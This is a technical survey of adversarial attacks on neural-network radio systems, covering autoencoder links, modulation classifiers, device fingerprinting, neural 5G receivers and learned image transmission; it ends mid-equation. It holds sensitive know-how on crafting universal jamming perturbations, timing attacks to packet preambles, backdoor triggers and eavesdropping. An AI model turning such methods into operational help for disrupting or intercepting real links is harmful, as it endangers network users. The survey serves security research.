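# Attacks on Learned Wireless Communication: Interference, Spoofing and Eavesdropping at the Physical Layer

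## What is a learned wireless link, and in what ways can it be attacked?

A learned wireless link is a radio connection in which neural networks do some or all of the signal processing that engineers have traditionally designed by hand. This processing happens at the physical layer, the part of a communication system that turns data into radio signals and back. In a fully learned link, one network produces the transmitted signal and another recovers the data from it. In other designs, a network handles only a few steps in the receiver, or works alongside the link to identify the type of signal or the device that sent it. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to small, deliberately constructed changes in their input. An attacker may be able to make such changes by transmitting a signal, because a radio receiver takes in whatever reaches its antenna.

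### From message to received signal

A transmitter starts with a message of, say, four bits, which can take 2⁴ = 16 values. It sends the message as a wave, varying the wave's strength (amplitude) and its position within its cycle (phase). Engineers write both as one complex number, called a symbol, whose distance from zero gives the amplitude and whose angle gives the phase. The number's real and imaginary parts are called I and Q, so raw radio recordings are called IQ samples. The rule that assigns bits to symbols is the modulation. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) has two possible symbols, each carrying one bit; QPSK has four, spaced around a circle; and 16-QAM has sixteen, arranged in a grid. Sending one symbol takes one "channel use".

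Most systems also add redundancy before they modulate. The Hamming (7,4) code, a textbook example, adds three check bits to every four data bits, which lets the receiver correct any single wrong bit among the seven.

The simplest model of the received signal is y = x + n, where x is the list of transmitted symbols, y is the list of received symbols, and n is noise, drawn independently for each symbol from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A real path also weakens the wave and rotates its phase. Reflections from walls and vehicles reinforce or cancel one another, and their combined effect changes as things move. This is called fading, and its simplest model is y = hx + n, where h is a complex number that describes the path at that moment. Knowledge of h is called channel state information (CSI). Receivers usually get it from pilots, which are symbols whose values both ends know in advance.

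Two measures appear throughout the literature. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is received signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, at 10 dB the signal is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at 20 dB it is a hundred times as powerful. Many papers instead plot a closely related measure, Eb/N0, which uses energy per information bit so that codes of different rates can be compared fairly. The block error rate (BLER) is the share of transmitted messages or code blocks that the receiver decodes wrongly. When a link is working normally, the BLER falls steeply as the SNR rises.

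### The autoencoder link

O'Shea and Hoydis (2017), in *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer*, observed that a transmitter, channel and receiver in sequence have the structure of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it to an intermediate form. Their autoencoder often adds redundancy, rather than removing it as an ordinary one does, so that the receiver can recover the input after the channel distorts the signal.

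*Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2019) targets a link that sends one of 16 messages in seven complex channel uses. The corresponding earlier example of O'Shea and Hoydis has seven real channel uses, half as many numbers. Message s enters as a "one-hot" vector, whose sixteen entries are all zero except for a one in position s. The encoder f passes this vector through two layers of weighted sums, the first followed by a simple non-linear function, and produces 14 real numbers, which make up seven complex symbols. A normalisation step then scales the symbols to a fixed power limit. Without the limit, training would raise the power until the noise no longer mattered.

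The channel is also a layer, but it has no trainable parameters and adds new Gaussian noise on every pass. The decoder g passes the 14 noisy numbers through two more layers and ends in a softmax, a function that produces sixteen positive values summing to one. These are the decoder's probabilities for the sixteen messages, and it outputs the most probable message.

Training minimises the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the message sent. With natural logarithms, the loss is zero when the decoder is certain and correct, 0.69 when p is one half, and 2.77 for a blind guess among sixteen messages. Stochastic gradient descent calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. Because the channel layer only adds noise, the gradients pass back through it to the encoder, and both ends adjust together. Random messages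 and simulated noise suffice as training data. O'Shea and Hoydis trained at a single noise level, an Eb/N0 of 7 dB, and tested across a range. Their network had 791 adjustable parameters, and the same layout with 14 channel numbers has 1,022.

Training produces a code that no one specified in advance. The encoder maps each of sixteen messages to a point in a 14-dimensional space, and the decoder divides that space into sixteen regions, one per message. In a case small enough to draw, with four messages and two real-valued channel uses, training converged on ordinary QPSK rotated by an arbitrary angle.

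In O'Shea and Hoydis's tests, all of them simulated, the learned link with seven real channel uses matched the BLER of BPSK with the Hamming (7,4) code and maximum-likelihood decoding, which chooses the codeword that best explains the received signal. When sending eight bits over eight uses, it beat uncoded BPSK at every noise level shown, but O'Shea and Hoydis acknowledged that a fair comparison would use a coded scheme with higher-order modulation. On a fading channel with three delayed paths, the plain autoencoder struggled to match a conventional scheme, and it did better only after they added a small network that estimated the channel and inverted its effect.

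The more serious limit is the number of messages, because a one-hot input needs an entry for each one, and a block of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible messages. More compact inputs exist, but O'Shea and Hoydis still described scaling to very large message sets as challenging. Attack results on the 16-message link therefore apply to a very small code and may not carry over to long ones. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) still describes the same chain of encoder, noise layer and softmax decoder, with n complex symbols and a rate of (log₂ M)/n bits per channel use for M messages.

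### Other learned parts of a radio

A modulation classifier identifies the modulation type of a received signal from a short run of IQ samples. Spectrum monitoring depends on this, and so does interception, because a listener who does not know the modulation can hardly begin to decode the signal. O'Shea and Hoydis trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the samples, and these were competitive in accuracy with classifiers built on expert-chosen features. A classification error mislabels the signal without corrupting the message it carries. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a QPSK signal that a classifier labels as 16-QAM after an attacker adds a small disturbance.

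Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by the traces its hardware leaves in its signal. Two phones of the same model have oscillators that run at very slightly different frequencies and amplifiers that distort in slightly different ways. A neural network trained on recordings from both can learn to tell them apart. This is appealing for authentication because someone who copies a password still lacks the owner's hardware. But the neural network relies on the signal it receives, and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks*, warn that specially constructed signals may deceive networks that identify small connected devices.

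Neural receivers leave the transmitter unchanged. A conventional 5G receiver estimates the channel from the pilots and interpolates between them (channel estimation), undoes the channel's effect (equalisation), and then calculates how much more likely each bit is to be a 0 than a 1 (demapping). A neural receiver does all three in one network, which takes in the whole grid of received symbols and outputs those likelihoods. Zheng, Jiang and Dai (2026) explain in *FM-Receiver* that most designs then pass the likelihoods to a conventional error-correcting decoder, which may repair some of the errors that an attacker induces in the network. They trace the idea of a neural receiver to a convolutional design named DeepRx and report that NVIDIA has implemented such receivers in real 5G systems. Their own design also does the decoding inside the network, so far only in simulation.

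Deep joint source-channel coding (DeepJSCC) takes an image or other data as input instead of a numbered message. Conventional systems compress the image into bits and then protect the bits with a code. O'Shea and Hoydis note that separating these stages is suboptimal for many practical channels and short blocks. A DeepJSCC encoder maps the pixels directly to channel symbols, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the received signal. Training typically minimises the difference between the original and rebuilt images. As noise increases, image quality tends to decline gradually, whereas a conventional system maintains quality and then fails abruptly, so studies report image quality instead of BLER. Much of the literature calls this approach semantic communication. The lack of an intermediate bit stream makes secrecy harder because standard encryption works on bits.

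### What an attacker may do

An attacker can transmit a signal that causes a receiver to make errors, or imitate a legitimate transmitter so that a receiver mistakes the attacker's signal for that transmitter's. An attacker can also influence the data a network is trained on, or eavesdrop to try to recover a message meant for another receiver.

Radio is an open medium, so signals are much easier to disturb, imitate and overhear than they would be on a cable. An antenna adds up everything that reaches it in its band, so an attacker can disturb a receiver by transmitting within range. Disturbing an image classifier inside a company's computers would instead require getting an altered file into them. Imitation is also easier because a radio receiver identifies senders from signals that anyone can transmit. Eavesdropping requires no transmission, so the sender has no sign of it. The eavesdropper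 receives a copy of x through a different path and with different noise.

Despite this openness, attackers face limits. Adesina and colleagues point out that the channel weakens an attacking signal and shifts its phase, so a carefully shaped disturbance may arrive in a different shape. A radio attacker also cannot normally submit test signals to a victim's classifier and see its outputs, as attackers of online image services often can.

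The open channel helps attackers least when they tamper with training, because engineers train most of these networks on simulated or recorded data that a transmitter in the street cannot reach. Adesina and colleagues state that a wireless adversary cannot directly manipulate a classifier's training data and has to work indirectly, for instance by jamming while the victim senses the spectrum. Radios that keep learning in service are more exposed, as are developers who use data from outside sources. Attackers may also seek information about the network itself. In membership inference, they try to determine whether a particular example was in the training set. Wang and colleagues define model inversion as reconstructing training data from a trained model, but in work on learned radio the term also means recovering a network's input from its output, such as an image from its transmitted symbols.

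### Perturbations, power and the jamming baseline

An attacker who disturbs the link adds a term to the basic equation: y = x + p + n, where p is the attacker's signal as it arrives at the receiver. If p is optimised against a particular network, it is an adversarial perturbation. Sadeghi and Larsson define this as the smallest p for which g(x + n + p) differs from g(x + n), which is the shortest shift that moves the received point across a border between two of the decoder's regions. Random noise of the same strength mostly moves the point in directions where no border is near.

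That definition assumes the attacker knows x, but an attacker generally does not know which message is coming. A universal perturbation is a single p designed to work for any of the sixteen messages. The attacker can compute it in advance and transmit it without knowing the message, but it will usually need more power than a perturbation designed for one message.

The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the received perturbation power divided by the received signal power, in decibels. At −6 dB, the perturbation has a quarter of the signal's power and half its amplitude. A perturbation with a low PSR can still be stronger than the noise. Adding the PSR to the SNR gives the perturbation's power relative to the noise, so with a PSR of −6 dB and an SNR of 10 dB, the perturbation is 4 dB above the noise, or about 2.5 times as powerful.

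Any extra power at the receiver does some harm, so a study has to show that optimising the interference adds to that harm. Studies usually compare the attack with jamming, meaning interference not optimised against the receiver's network, in the form of Gaussian noise with the same PSR. In the example just given, such a jammer would lower the ratio of signal to total interference from 10 dB to about 4.6 dB. Theory supports using Gaussian noise, because for a link with an ideal Gaussian code, no other jamming signal of equal power reduces the achievable information rate more. A code with 16 messages is far from that ideal, so Gaussian noise is a reasonable common reference but not necessarily the most harmful conventional jamming. Sadeghi and Larsson asked for comparisons with more advanced jamming.

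### Standards and deployment by late 2026

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the consortium that writes the specifications for mobile networks, has brought neural networks into the radio interface in a few supporting roles. In Release 18, it studied three: feedback of channel state information (CSI) from the phone to the base station, beam management (choosing the direction of a transmission), and positioning. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Release 19 turned parts of this work into binding specifications for one-sided models, which run wholly in the phone or wholly in the network. 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0* lists beam management, CSI prediction and positioning. For CSI prediction, 3GPP supports only forecasts over time by a model in the phone.

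Two-sided CSI compression is closer to the autoencoder link. A network in the phone compresses the channel report and a matching network in the base station expands it. Release 19 left this method under study, but 3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) records that by February 2026 it had moved to normative work, the stage at which specifications are written. The hard part is making one vendor's encoder work with another's decoder. In one training arrangement that Gao and colleagues describe, the two sides train separately and share datasets. An attacker might be able to tamper with a shared dataset without any radio transmission.

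The models themselves are not part of the standard. *6G as It Is Actually Being Built* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of 30 June 2026, 3GPP was specifying the functions that support them, such as data collection, model delivery and performance monitoring. The emerging 6G design keeps 5G's OFDM, which spreads data over many narrow parallel frequencies, and its LDPC family of error-correcting codes. Enhancements to waveform and modulation were still undecided, with the radio study due to finish in June 2027 and the main protocol specifications due to freeze in December 2028. Nothing agreed so far replaces coding and modulation with a jointly trained encoder and decoder.

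Neural receivers are harder to count because they need no standard. Lin (2026), in *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface*, explains that a phone can use one to read ordinary signals without disclosing this to the base station. The two must coordinate when the base station starts to send fewer pilots because the phone has a better receiver. A working draft circulated at 3GPP in November 2025 included that idea among proposed 6G topics. Rohde & Schwarz, a maker of test equipment, demonstrated a learned base-station receiver with Nokia Bell Labs at the MWC trade fair in 2026. Ericsson has put AI models into existing radios and baseband units. De Looper (2026), in *Ericsson AI in RAN*, reports throughput gains of up to 15% in trials with T-Mobile, but this figure doesn't show which functions the models had taken over.

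Lin sees transmission without pilots, which relies on a transmitter and receiver designed together, as long-term research rather than a target for the first 6G standard. The full autoencoder link, which O'Shea and Hoydis introduced in 2017, is also still an active research subject. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) is a tutorial devoted to it.

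## What do the studies assume the attacker knows and can reach?

Researchers choose what their attacker knows and where in the system the attacker can act. An attacker who has the decoder's weights, the message and the state of the channel can calculate a damaging signal exactly, while one with only an antenna and general knowledge of the protocol has to guess most of this information. Two studies may therefore describe very different dangers even when they use the same kind of network and the same perturbation power.

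### Where the disturbance enters

*Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) sorts attacks into three categories by where the perturbation joins the signal. The adversary is a transmitter that tries to hide from an eavesdropper by making the eavesdropper's modulation classifier err, while a cooperating receiver can still read the message. The same categories can describe a hostile attacker, though their names then fit less well.

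With "direct access", the attacker adds the perturbation to the classifier's input, inside the eavesdropper's signal processing. Noise, fading and timing errors don't alter it, and the cooperating receiver never picks it up. Flowers and colleagues consider this kind of access useful for finding a classifier's worst-case weakness but less realistic for radio, because it assumes the attacker has already compromised the equipment.

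"Self protect" is their name for a perturbation that the transmitter adds to its own signal. The signal and perturbation leave the same antenna together, so they stay aligned and pass through the same channel. The perturbation also reaches the cooperating receiver and uses part of the transmitter's power. A study of this arrangement therefore has to count bit errors at the cooperating receiver as well as the eavesdropper's mistakes.

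In the "cover" position, a separate device sends the perturbation, which combines with the transmitter's signal only at the eavesdropper. Flowers and colleagues imagined one capable device protecting several transmitters that lack the size or battery to produce the perturbation themselves. The devices cannot rely on synchronisation, so the perturbation has to work at any time shift relative to the signal. Flowers and colleagues defined this position but left its study to future work. Of the positions, it most resembles an ordinary attack on a radio link, in which the attacker controls neither end.

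Some later studies fall between these positions. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate attacking transmitters, as in cover, but assumes they are synchronized with the link under attack. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker, 2026) describes a jammer but adds its signal at the receiver's antennas with no path between the two, which is close to direct access.

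### What a transmitting attacker has to know

An attacker who knows a network's weights can use its gradients to calculate which small change to each received sample would raise the network's error fastest. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the power limit. An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate model and use its gradients instead, hoping that the target has learned similar decision boundaries.

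An attacker may also have partial knowledge. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, distinguish an attacker who knows the network but lacks its training data from one who has the data but doesn't know the network. Full knowledge is plausible too. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Secure Semantic Communications in the Age of Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that standards and open-source releases may make models public, and that a legitimate user may later misuse authorised access. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by exchanging updates, a malicious participant sees those updates.

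Both gradient methods tailor the perturbation to one signal. That signal is available in advance to a transmitter protecting itself, but normally not to an outsider. Ma and colleagues therefore use a universal perturbation for practical attacks.

At the other extreme, Saini and colleagues' stated threat model gives the attacker the receiver's weights and the exact state of the channel. Their procedure also uses the transmitted codeword and the exact noise sample the receiver will face. No real attacker could know that noise beforehand, so the tailored attack measures how badly the receiver can fail under the worst input of a given power. In a second test, they apply a perturbation to channel states it was not designed for, though the attacker still has the weights.

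The attacker's own channel to the receiver is another unknown. If the attacker sends q over a path described by the complex number g, the received signal is y = hx + gq + n. To deliver a chosen perturbation p, the attacker has to send q = p/g, which requires knowing g. A phase error in the attacker's estimate of g rotates the whole perturbation.

An attacker with one antenna cannot produce every perturbation at a receiver with several, even if it knows the channel perfectly. In Saini and colleagues' simulation, the receiver has two antennas and takes in 14 OFDM symbols on 128 subcarriers, which makes 3,584 complex numbers, and the attacker can set each one freely. A real attacker with one antenna could choose only 1,792 numbers, one per symbol and subcarrier, because the channel determines how each number appears at both receiving antennas. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's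 channel would restrict the possible perturbations and that the receiver could estimate this channel. They present their result as a weakness of the receiver model and do not claim that the attack is feasible over the air.

Jiang and colleagues include this path and assume the attackers have a good deal of information about it. The attackers feed channel estimates into a network that generates the perturbation. A central controller also has the receivers' positions and the noise level while preparing the attack.

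The attacker also has to get the timing and phase right. A perturbation that arrives half a cycle late has its sign reversed, so it pushes the received point away from the border it was meant to cross. At 3.5 GHz, the carrier frequency in Saini and colleagues' simulation, half a wavelength is about 4.3 centimetres, so changing the length of the attacker's path by that much is enough to reverse the perturbation. Saini and colleagues assume perfect synchronisation in time and frequency, and Jiang and colleagues also assume all parties are synchronised.

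Ma and colleagues work out how an attacker might align in time when attacking the identification of LoRa devices, which are low-power radios for sensors and similar equipment. A LoRa packet opens with eight repetitions of a publicly known preamble. The attacker listens to the first two, synchronises as any receiver would, and then switches to transmitting. Ma and colleagues add a further delay of up to one millisecond for signal travel and processing, so the attack doesn't affect the opening of the packet. For comparison, they include an attacker who transmits continuously without aligning.

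The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) describes power at the receiver, so a limit on PSR does not by itself show how much power the attacker must transmit. If the attacker's path loses 20 dB more than the legitimate one, a PSR of −10 dB requires the attacker to transmit with ten times the legitimate transmitter's power. The attacker must also know how strong the legitimate signal is when it arrives, which *DeepGuard* (Chi, He and colleagues, 2025) names as a key obstacle to real attacks on DeepJSCC. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal does not have to guess this, but at a PSR of −10 dB it must use one eleventh of its total power for the perturbation.

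Hardware also restricts the attacker. Flowers and colleagues note that a receiver's filters may remove the high-frequency parts of a perturbation, that power amplifiers distort it, and that the analogue-to-digital converter's limited precision may round it to coarse steps. A directional antenna helps the attacker if they know where the receiver is.

### Feedback from the target

*Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) explains why a radio attacker cannot query a classifier directly. The attacker's antenna is in a different place from the target's, so it receives a different version of the same transmission. The classifier's output stays inside the target's network. The attacker may also record different quantities than the target does, such as signal strength instead of IQ samples.

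The attacker's remaining option is to observe the target's behaviour. In one of their simulations, a classifier decides whether a radar is occupying a frequency band, and a 5G base station transmits only when the classifier finds the band free. The attacker cannot see that decision but can detect whether the receiving phone returns an acknowledgement, so it trains a network on its own measurements to predict whether the phone will send one. This surrogate's inputs and outputs differ from the target's, but it still indicates when to jam. The geometry favours the attacker because the signal source is 1,000 metres from the target and 1,010 metres from the attacker, which makes the average path loss almost the same for both.

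A spoofing attacker also needs feedback. In Sagduyu and colleagues' second simulation, the attacker has to find out which signals the base station accepts as coming from a legitimate phone. It can monitor the base station's responses or notice which phone starts to communicate as an authenticated user. Neither method gives the attacker the classifier's confidence, which an attacker might get from an online service.

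### Knowing the training data and changing it

An attacker who knows only the training data, or has similar data, can build a better surrogate. Adesina and colleagues warn that data recorded over the air have passed through a channel, so they are imperfect and the surrogate's quality depends on that channel. Ma and colleagues add that an eavesdropper cannot control when the victim's devices transmit or how clearly their signals arrive. They suggest that the attacker buy devices that use the same protocol and record those instead.

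Changing the training data requires much deeper access. In a backdoor or Trojan attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and labels them falsely, so that the trained network errs whenever the trigger reappears. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification*, object that earlier attacks of this kind edit a finished dataset, which requires an intruder to get past security monitoring. The operator may also restore a clean copy afterwards, and the stored samples may be in a normalised form that is harder to manipulate.

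Their alternative introduces the trigger before the dataset exists. The attacker slightly raises the amplitude of samples that lie just below the level at which the transmitter's power amplifier clips, and the resulting distortion becomes the trigger. The attacker doesn't have to edit recorded samples, but still needs access to the signal before it reaches the amplifier. The attacker also changes the labels of the affected samples, which in most systems would require access to the dataset or the process that labels it. The attack is therefore "physical" in how the trigger arises, but the attacker is still something of an insider. To reproduce the trigger later, the attacker must first probe the amplifier with known inputs and build a model of its behaviour.

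If a radio keeps learning while in service, an outsider can corrupt its training data indirectly. Sagduyu and colleagues describe a transmitter that adds a training example whenever it sends data and receives no acknowledgement. An attacker who jams transmissions that would have succeeded causes the transmitter to record wrong labels.

### What an eavesdropper has

For a passive listener, the important assumption is how much of the coding system it has, since it needs no power budget and no alignment with anyone else's signal. Tang and colleagues classify eavesdroppers on semantic links by role access and model access. Role access is whether the eavesdropper has gained authorised access to the encoder or decoder by taking part in the system as a legitimate sender or receiver. Model access is how much the eavesdropper knows about the model, from its full structure and weights down to partial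 knowledge, such as the type of training data.

Combining the two produces four threat models, for which Tang and colleagues write "glass-box" and "closed-box" instead of white-box and black-box:

- In glass-box decoder-based eavesdropping, the listener has the decoder and simply runs it on the intercepted signal.
- A glass-box encoder-only eavesdropper has the encoder's weights but no decoder. The usual method is model inversion: start from a candidate image, encode it, compare the result with the interception, and adjust the image until the two agree.
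- In the closed-box encoder-only case, the eavesdropper lacks the weights but knows the general type of decoder, the characteristics of the channel and the kind of data in transit. It gathers matching inputs and outputs and trains an approximate decoder from them.
- A fully closed-box eavesdropper has no prior knowledge of the architecture or the training data and has to learn a decoder from public datasets and substitute designs.

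Chi and colleagues use a similar division. Their eavesdropper may know both the encoder and the decoder, only one of them, or neither. They observe that knowing the decoder alone is as useful as knowing both, since the eavesdropper only wants to decode. A leaked receiver model is therefore more serious for an operator than a leaked transmitter model.

In their version of the last case, Chi and colleagues also explain how an outsider would obtain matching inputs and outputs, which Tang and colleagues leave rather open. The eavesdropper buys or otherwise acquires a transmitter that contains the encoder, feeds it known images and records what it sends, without ever seeing the model's weights. Chi and colleagues further assume that the eavesdropper knows the general category of the images, such as faces or traffic scenes, and can therefore choose similar ones for training. They acknowledge that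 this strengthens the attacker.

An eavesdropper also needs channel state information (CSI), which Tang and colleagues do not include among their dimensions. Chi and colleagues criticise earlier simulations of eavesdropping on DeepJSCC, including Chen and colleagues' model inversion attack, for using either a channel with only noise or a fading channel that the eavesdropper knows perfectly. They also object that even the supposedly black-box attacks use the target's original training data.

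An eavesdropper can estimate its channel fairly easily because many radio formats begin each packet with a public preamble. In Chi and colleagues' system, part of this preamble consists of two identical symbols of 64 samples each. The eavesdropper, like the legitimate receiver, averages the two received copies and divides the result by the known values to estimate the channel on each subcarrier. An attacker who transmits cannot estimate the channel it needs as easily, because the attack depends on the path from the attacker to the receiver, while the preamble reveals the path from the sender to the attacker.

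The studies also make assumptions about the quality of the eavesdropper's channel. Chi and colleagues note that many proposed protections rely on the eavesdropper having a worse channel than the legitimate receiver. In one of their two layouts, they give the eavesdropper the better channel by placing it closer to the transmitter.

### Why "black-box" can mean several things

Most authors agree that a black-box attacker lacks the weights. They disagree about what the attacker has instead.

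Flowers and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the complete training dataset but knows nothing about the network's design or weights. They apply the term to an earlier attack by Sadeghi and Larsson on modulation classifiers. Ma and colleagues' black-box attacker lacks the dataset too, and so has to collect substitute data and train a substitute network. In their basic black-box test, the attacker's recordings come from the same ten devices as the victim's, and the substitute network differs from the target by one or two layers. They use other devices and a different family of network only in later tests.

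Sagduyu and colleagues define a black-box attack as one in which the attacker submits samples to the target classifier, records the labels and trains a surrogate on them. This is the standard meaning for online services, but they explain that a radio attacker cannot follow this procedure directly. Ma and colleagues likewise reject an earlier query-based attack on fingerprinting because the victim is unlikely to cooperate. In Chi and colleagues' work on eavesdropping, "black-box" means that the attacker physically has a transmitter and can query the encoder without limit in their own laboratory.

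These attackers face different obstacles. Anyone can obtain the encoder in a mass-market phone by buying one, but a military radio may never be for sale. The training dataset may be publicly available or proprietary. Black-box success rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared without knowing which substitute each attacker was given.

### How evenly the studies cover these assumptions

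Jiang and colleagues compare their work with 17 earlier studies, all of which consider a single attacker. By their account, only four of the 17 model the channel between the attacker and the receiver. Three of these are by Kim and colleagues, including a 2022 paper on channel-aware attacks against signal classifiers. The fourth, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues themselves, is the only one of the four that attacks an autoencoder link.

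The count is a rough guide. Jiang and colleagues chose the studies to show what was new in their own, and they included work on defences and poisoned training data, where the attacker's radio path may matter less. One entry is also hard to interpret, because they describe an attack by Zhang and colleagues (2024) as adapting to changing attack channels but mark it as leaving the attack channel out. Even with that study added, fewer than a third would include the attack channel, which every transmitted perturbation has to pass through.

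The test setting matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes simulation, in which both hardware and channel are virtual, from emulation, in which real radios transmit through a controllable, repeatable artificial channel. An over-the-air test uses real radios and a real channel. Ma and colleagues' work fits none of these categories because they recorded real devices over the air and then added the perturbations in software, after the receiver's initial processing. Among the twelve studies below, only Chi and colleagues carried out the attack itself over the air, and their attacker only listens.

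| Study | Target | What the attacker knows or holds | Attacker's position and channel | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson, on classifiers | Modulation classifier | Weights, or only the training data | Direct access, no channel | Simulation |
| Sadeghi and Larsson, on autoencoders | Autoencoder link | No need to know the current message | Own channel left out | Simulation |
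| Flowers and colleagues | Eavesdropper's modulation classifier | Weights and the signal being sent | Direct access, or added at the transmitter | Simulation |
| Kim and colleagues (2022) | Signal classifiers | Channels to the receivers | Separate transmitter, own channel modelled | Simulation |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | Autoencoder link | Channels into the receiver | Separate transmitter, own channel modelled | Simulation |
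| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | Autoencoder link with several receivers | Channel estimates, receiver positions | Several synchronised transmitters, changing channels | Simulation |
| Saini and colleagues | Neural 5G receivers | Weights, codeword, noise and link channel; unseen channels in a second test | At the receiver's antennas, own channel left out | Simulation |
| Ma and colleagues | Radio fingerprinting | From full knowledge down to substitute devices and network | Added after initial processing, delay included | Real recordings, perturbation added in software |
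| Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) | Spectrum sensing and phone authentication | Own measurements, acknowledgements, signs of acceptance | Separate transmitter that hears a different channel | Simulation |
| Salmi and Bogucka | Modulation classifier | Signals before the amplifier, labels, amplifier probes | Trigger sent alongside the test signal | Simulation |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepJSCC images | Original training data | Listener on an idealised channel | Simulation |
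| Chi and colleagues | DeepJSCC images | Encoder, decoder, both, or a purchased transmitter | Listener who estimates CSI from the preamble | Over the air |

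## How can a small transmitted signal make a learned decoder fail?

In 2019, Sadeghi and Larsson showed how an attacker with little power can push an autoencoder link's received signal across one of its decoder's decision boundaries. Later attacks on such links differ mostly in how the attacker searches for a signal that does this.

### Finding the push

Sadeghi and Larsson look for the shortest signal p that changes the decoder's output when added to a received point w, which is the transmitted signal plus noise. Length is Euclidean, so the shortest p also has the least energy. No formula gives this p because the decoder's decision regions have irregular shapes, and a search that reaches one border may have missed a nearer one in another direction.

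They therefore approximate it with the fast gradient method. Close to w, the cross-entropy loss L for the true message s behaves like a sloping plane:

L(w + p, s) ≈ L(w, s) + pᵀ∇L(w, s)

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises with each of the 14 received numbers. For a p of fixed length, the last term is largest when p points the same way as the gradient, so the attacker sets p = α∇L, where α controls the length. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network. The plane is a good approximation only near w, so this p may not be the shortest one that makes the decoder fail.

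The gradient also depends on s, which the attacker doesn't know. Sadeghi and Larsson's solution is a universal perturbation, which they build up step by step. They took the idea from computer vision, where researchers had combined perturbations made for individual images into one that works on many images. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with p = 0.
2. Pick a random message, encode it, add fresh noise and the current p, and decode the result.
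3. If the decoder still recovers the message, calculate a further push that makes it fail, and add that push to p.
4. If p now exceeds the power limit, scale it down to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, for ten random messages in all.

With ten draws, the procedure cannot visit all sixteen messages.

### How much a well-aimed signal gains

Sadeghi and Larsson limit the average energy of each real number in the signal to 0.5, so the 14 numbers together carry an energy of 7. At a PSR of −6 dB, the attacker can use about a quarter of that, or 1.76. The perturbation is then √1.76 ≈ 1.33 long, compared with √7 ≈ 2.65 for the signal.

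An attacker who knows the direction of the nearest border can put all 1.76 of its energy into that direction. A Gaussian jammer with the same energy spreads it over all 14 dimensions, so on average only 1.76/14 ≈ 0.13 falls along that direction. By this measure, aiming can gain at most a factor of 14, or about 11.5 dB, over isotropic noise.

A single perturbation for all sixteen messages gains less over noise. If A and B are neighbouring messages, a push that moves A straight towards B's region moves B away from A's. To make B fail as well, p needs a component that points towards some other region, and that component uses part of the energy. If the attacker divides the energy of 1.76 equally among four perpendicular directions, each gets 0.44, and the gain over noise in each falls to about 5.4 dB.

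A universal perturbation can do serious damage even if it works on only a few messages. If it makes two of the sixteen fail every time and doesn't affect the rest, the BLER is already 12.5%.

Sadeghi and Larsson simulated the attack on a channel with Gaussian noise and plotted block error rate against Eb/N0 at several perturbation-to-signal ratios. The universal perturbation raised the block error rate by orders of magnitude, even at low perturbation-to-signal ratios, and raised it more than Gaussian jamming of equal power did.

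### Doing without the weights and the timing

That attack assumes that the attacker knows the decoder's weights and that each element of p arrives together with the matching element of the signal. Sadeghi and Larsson then dropped both assumptions.

In place of the weights, they used a surrogate: a substitute autoencoder with fully connected layers, while the target had convolutional ones.

To remove the need for alignment, the attacker generates many universal perturbations on the substitute, shifts each by a random amount of time, and keeps those that still cause many errors. The printed algorithm selects the ones with the lowest BLER, but the accompanying explanation shows that this is a mistake. The attacker scales the chosen perturbations to unit length, stacks them as the rows of a matrix, and applies singular value decomposition. The first right singular vector is the direction v with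 the largest total squared overlap with the rows, so it captures what the shift-resistant perturbations have in common. The decomposition does not determine the sign of v, and v and −v push towards different borders, so an attacker would benefit from trying both on the substitute.

Sadeghi and Larsson expected this to be hard because the input has only 14 dimensions, and effective perturbations are generally easier to find in inputs with many dimensions. The shifted signal still caused more errors than jamming of equal power. They repeated the attack on ten models with different weights and saw the same trend. They tested shifts in time on a channel with noise but no fading, which would also change the perturbation's strength and phase.

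### Generating a new perturbation each time

Sadeghi and Larsson's procedure produces one fixed vector. A generator is a small network that turns random numbers into perturbations, so the attacker can send a different one each time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack*, trained one against a link that sends 16 messages over seven real channel uses. Their generator takes in five random numbers, outputs seven, and has 543 adjustable parameters. They trained it alongside a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish perturbed signals from clean ones. Such a pair is called a generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator's loss is

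L_G = −λD(r + G(m)) + (1 − λ) Σ c log I(r + G(m))

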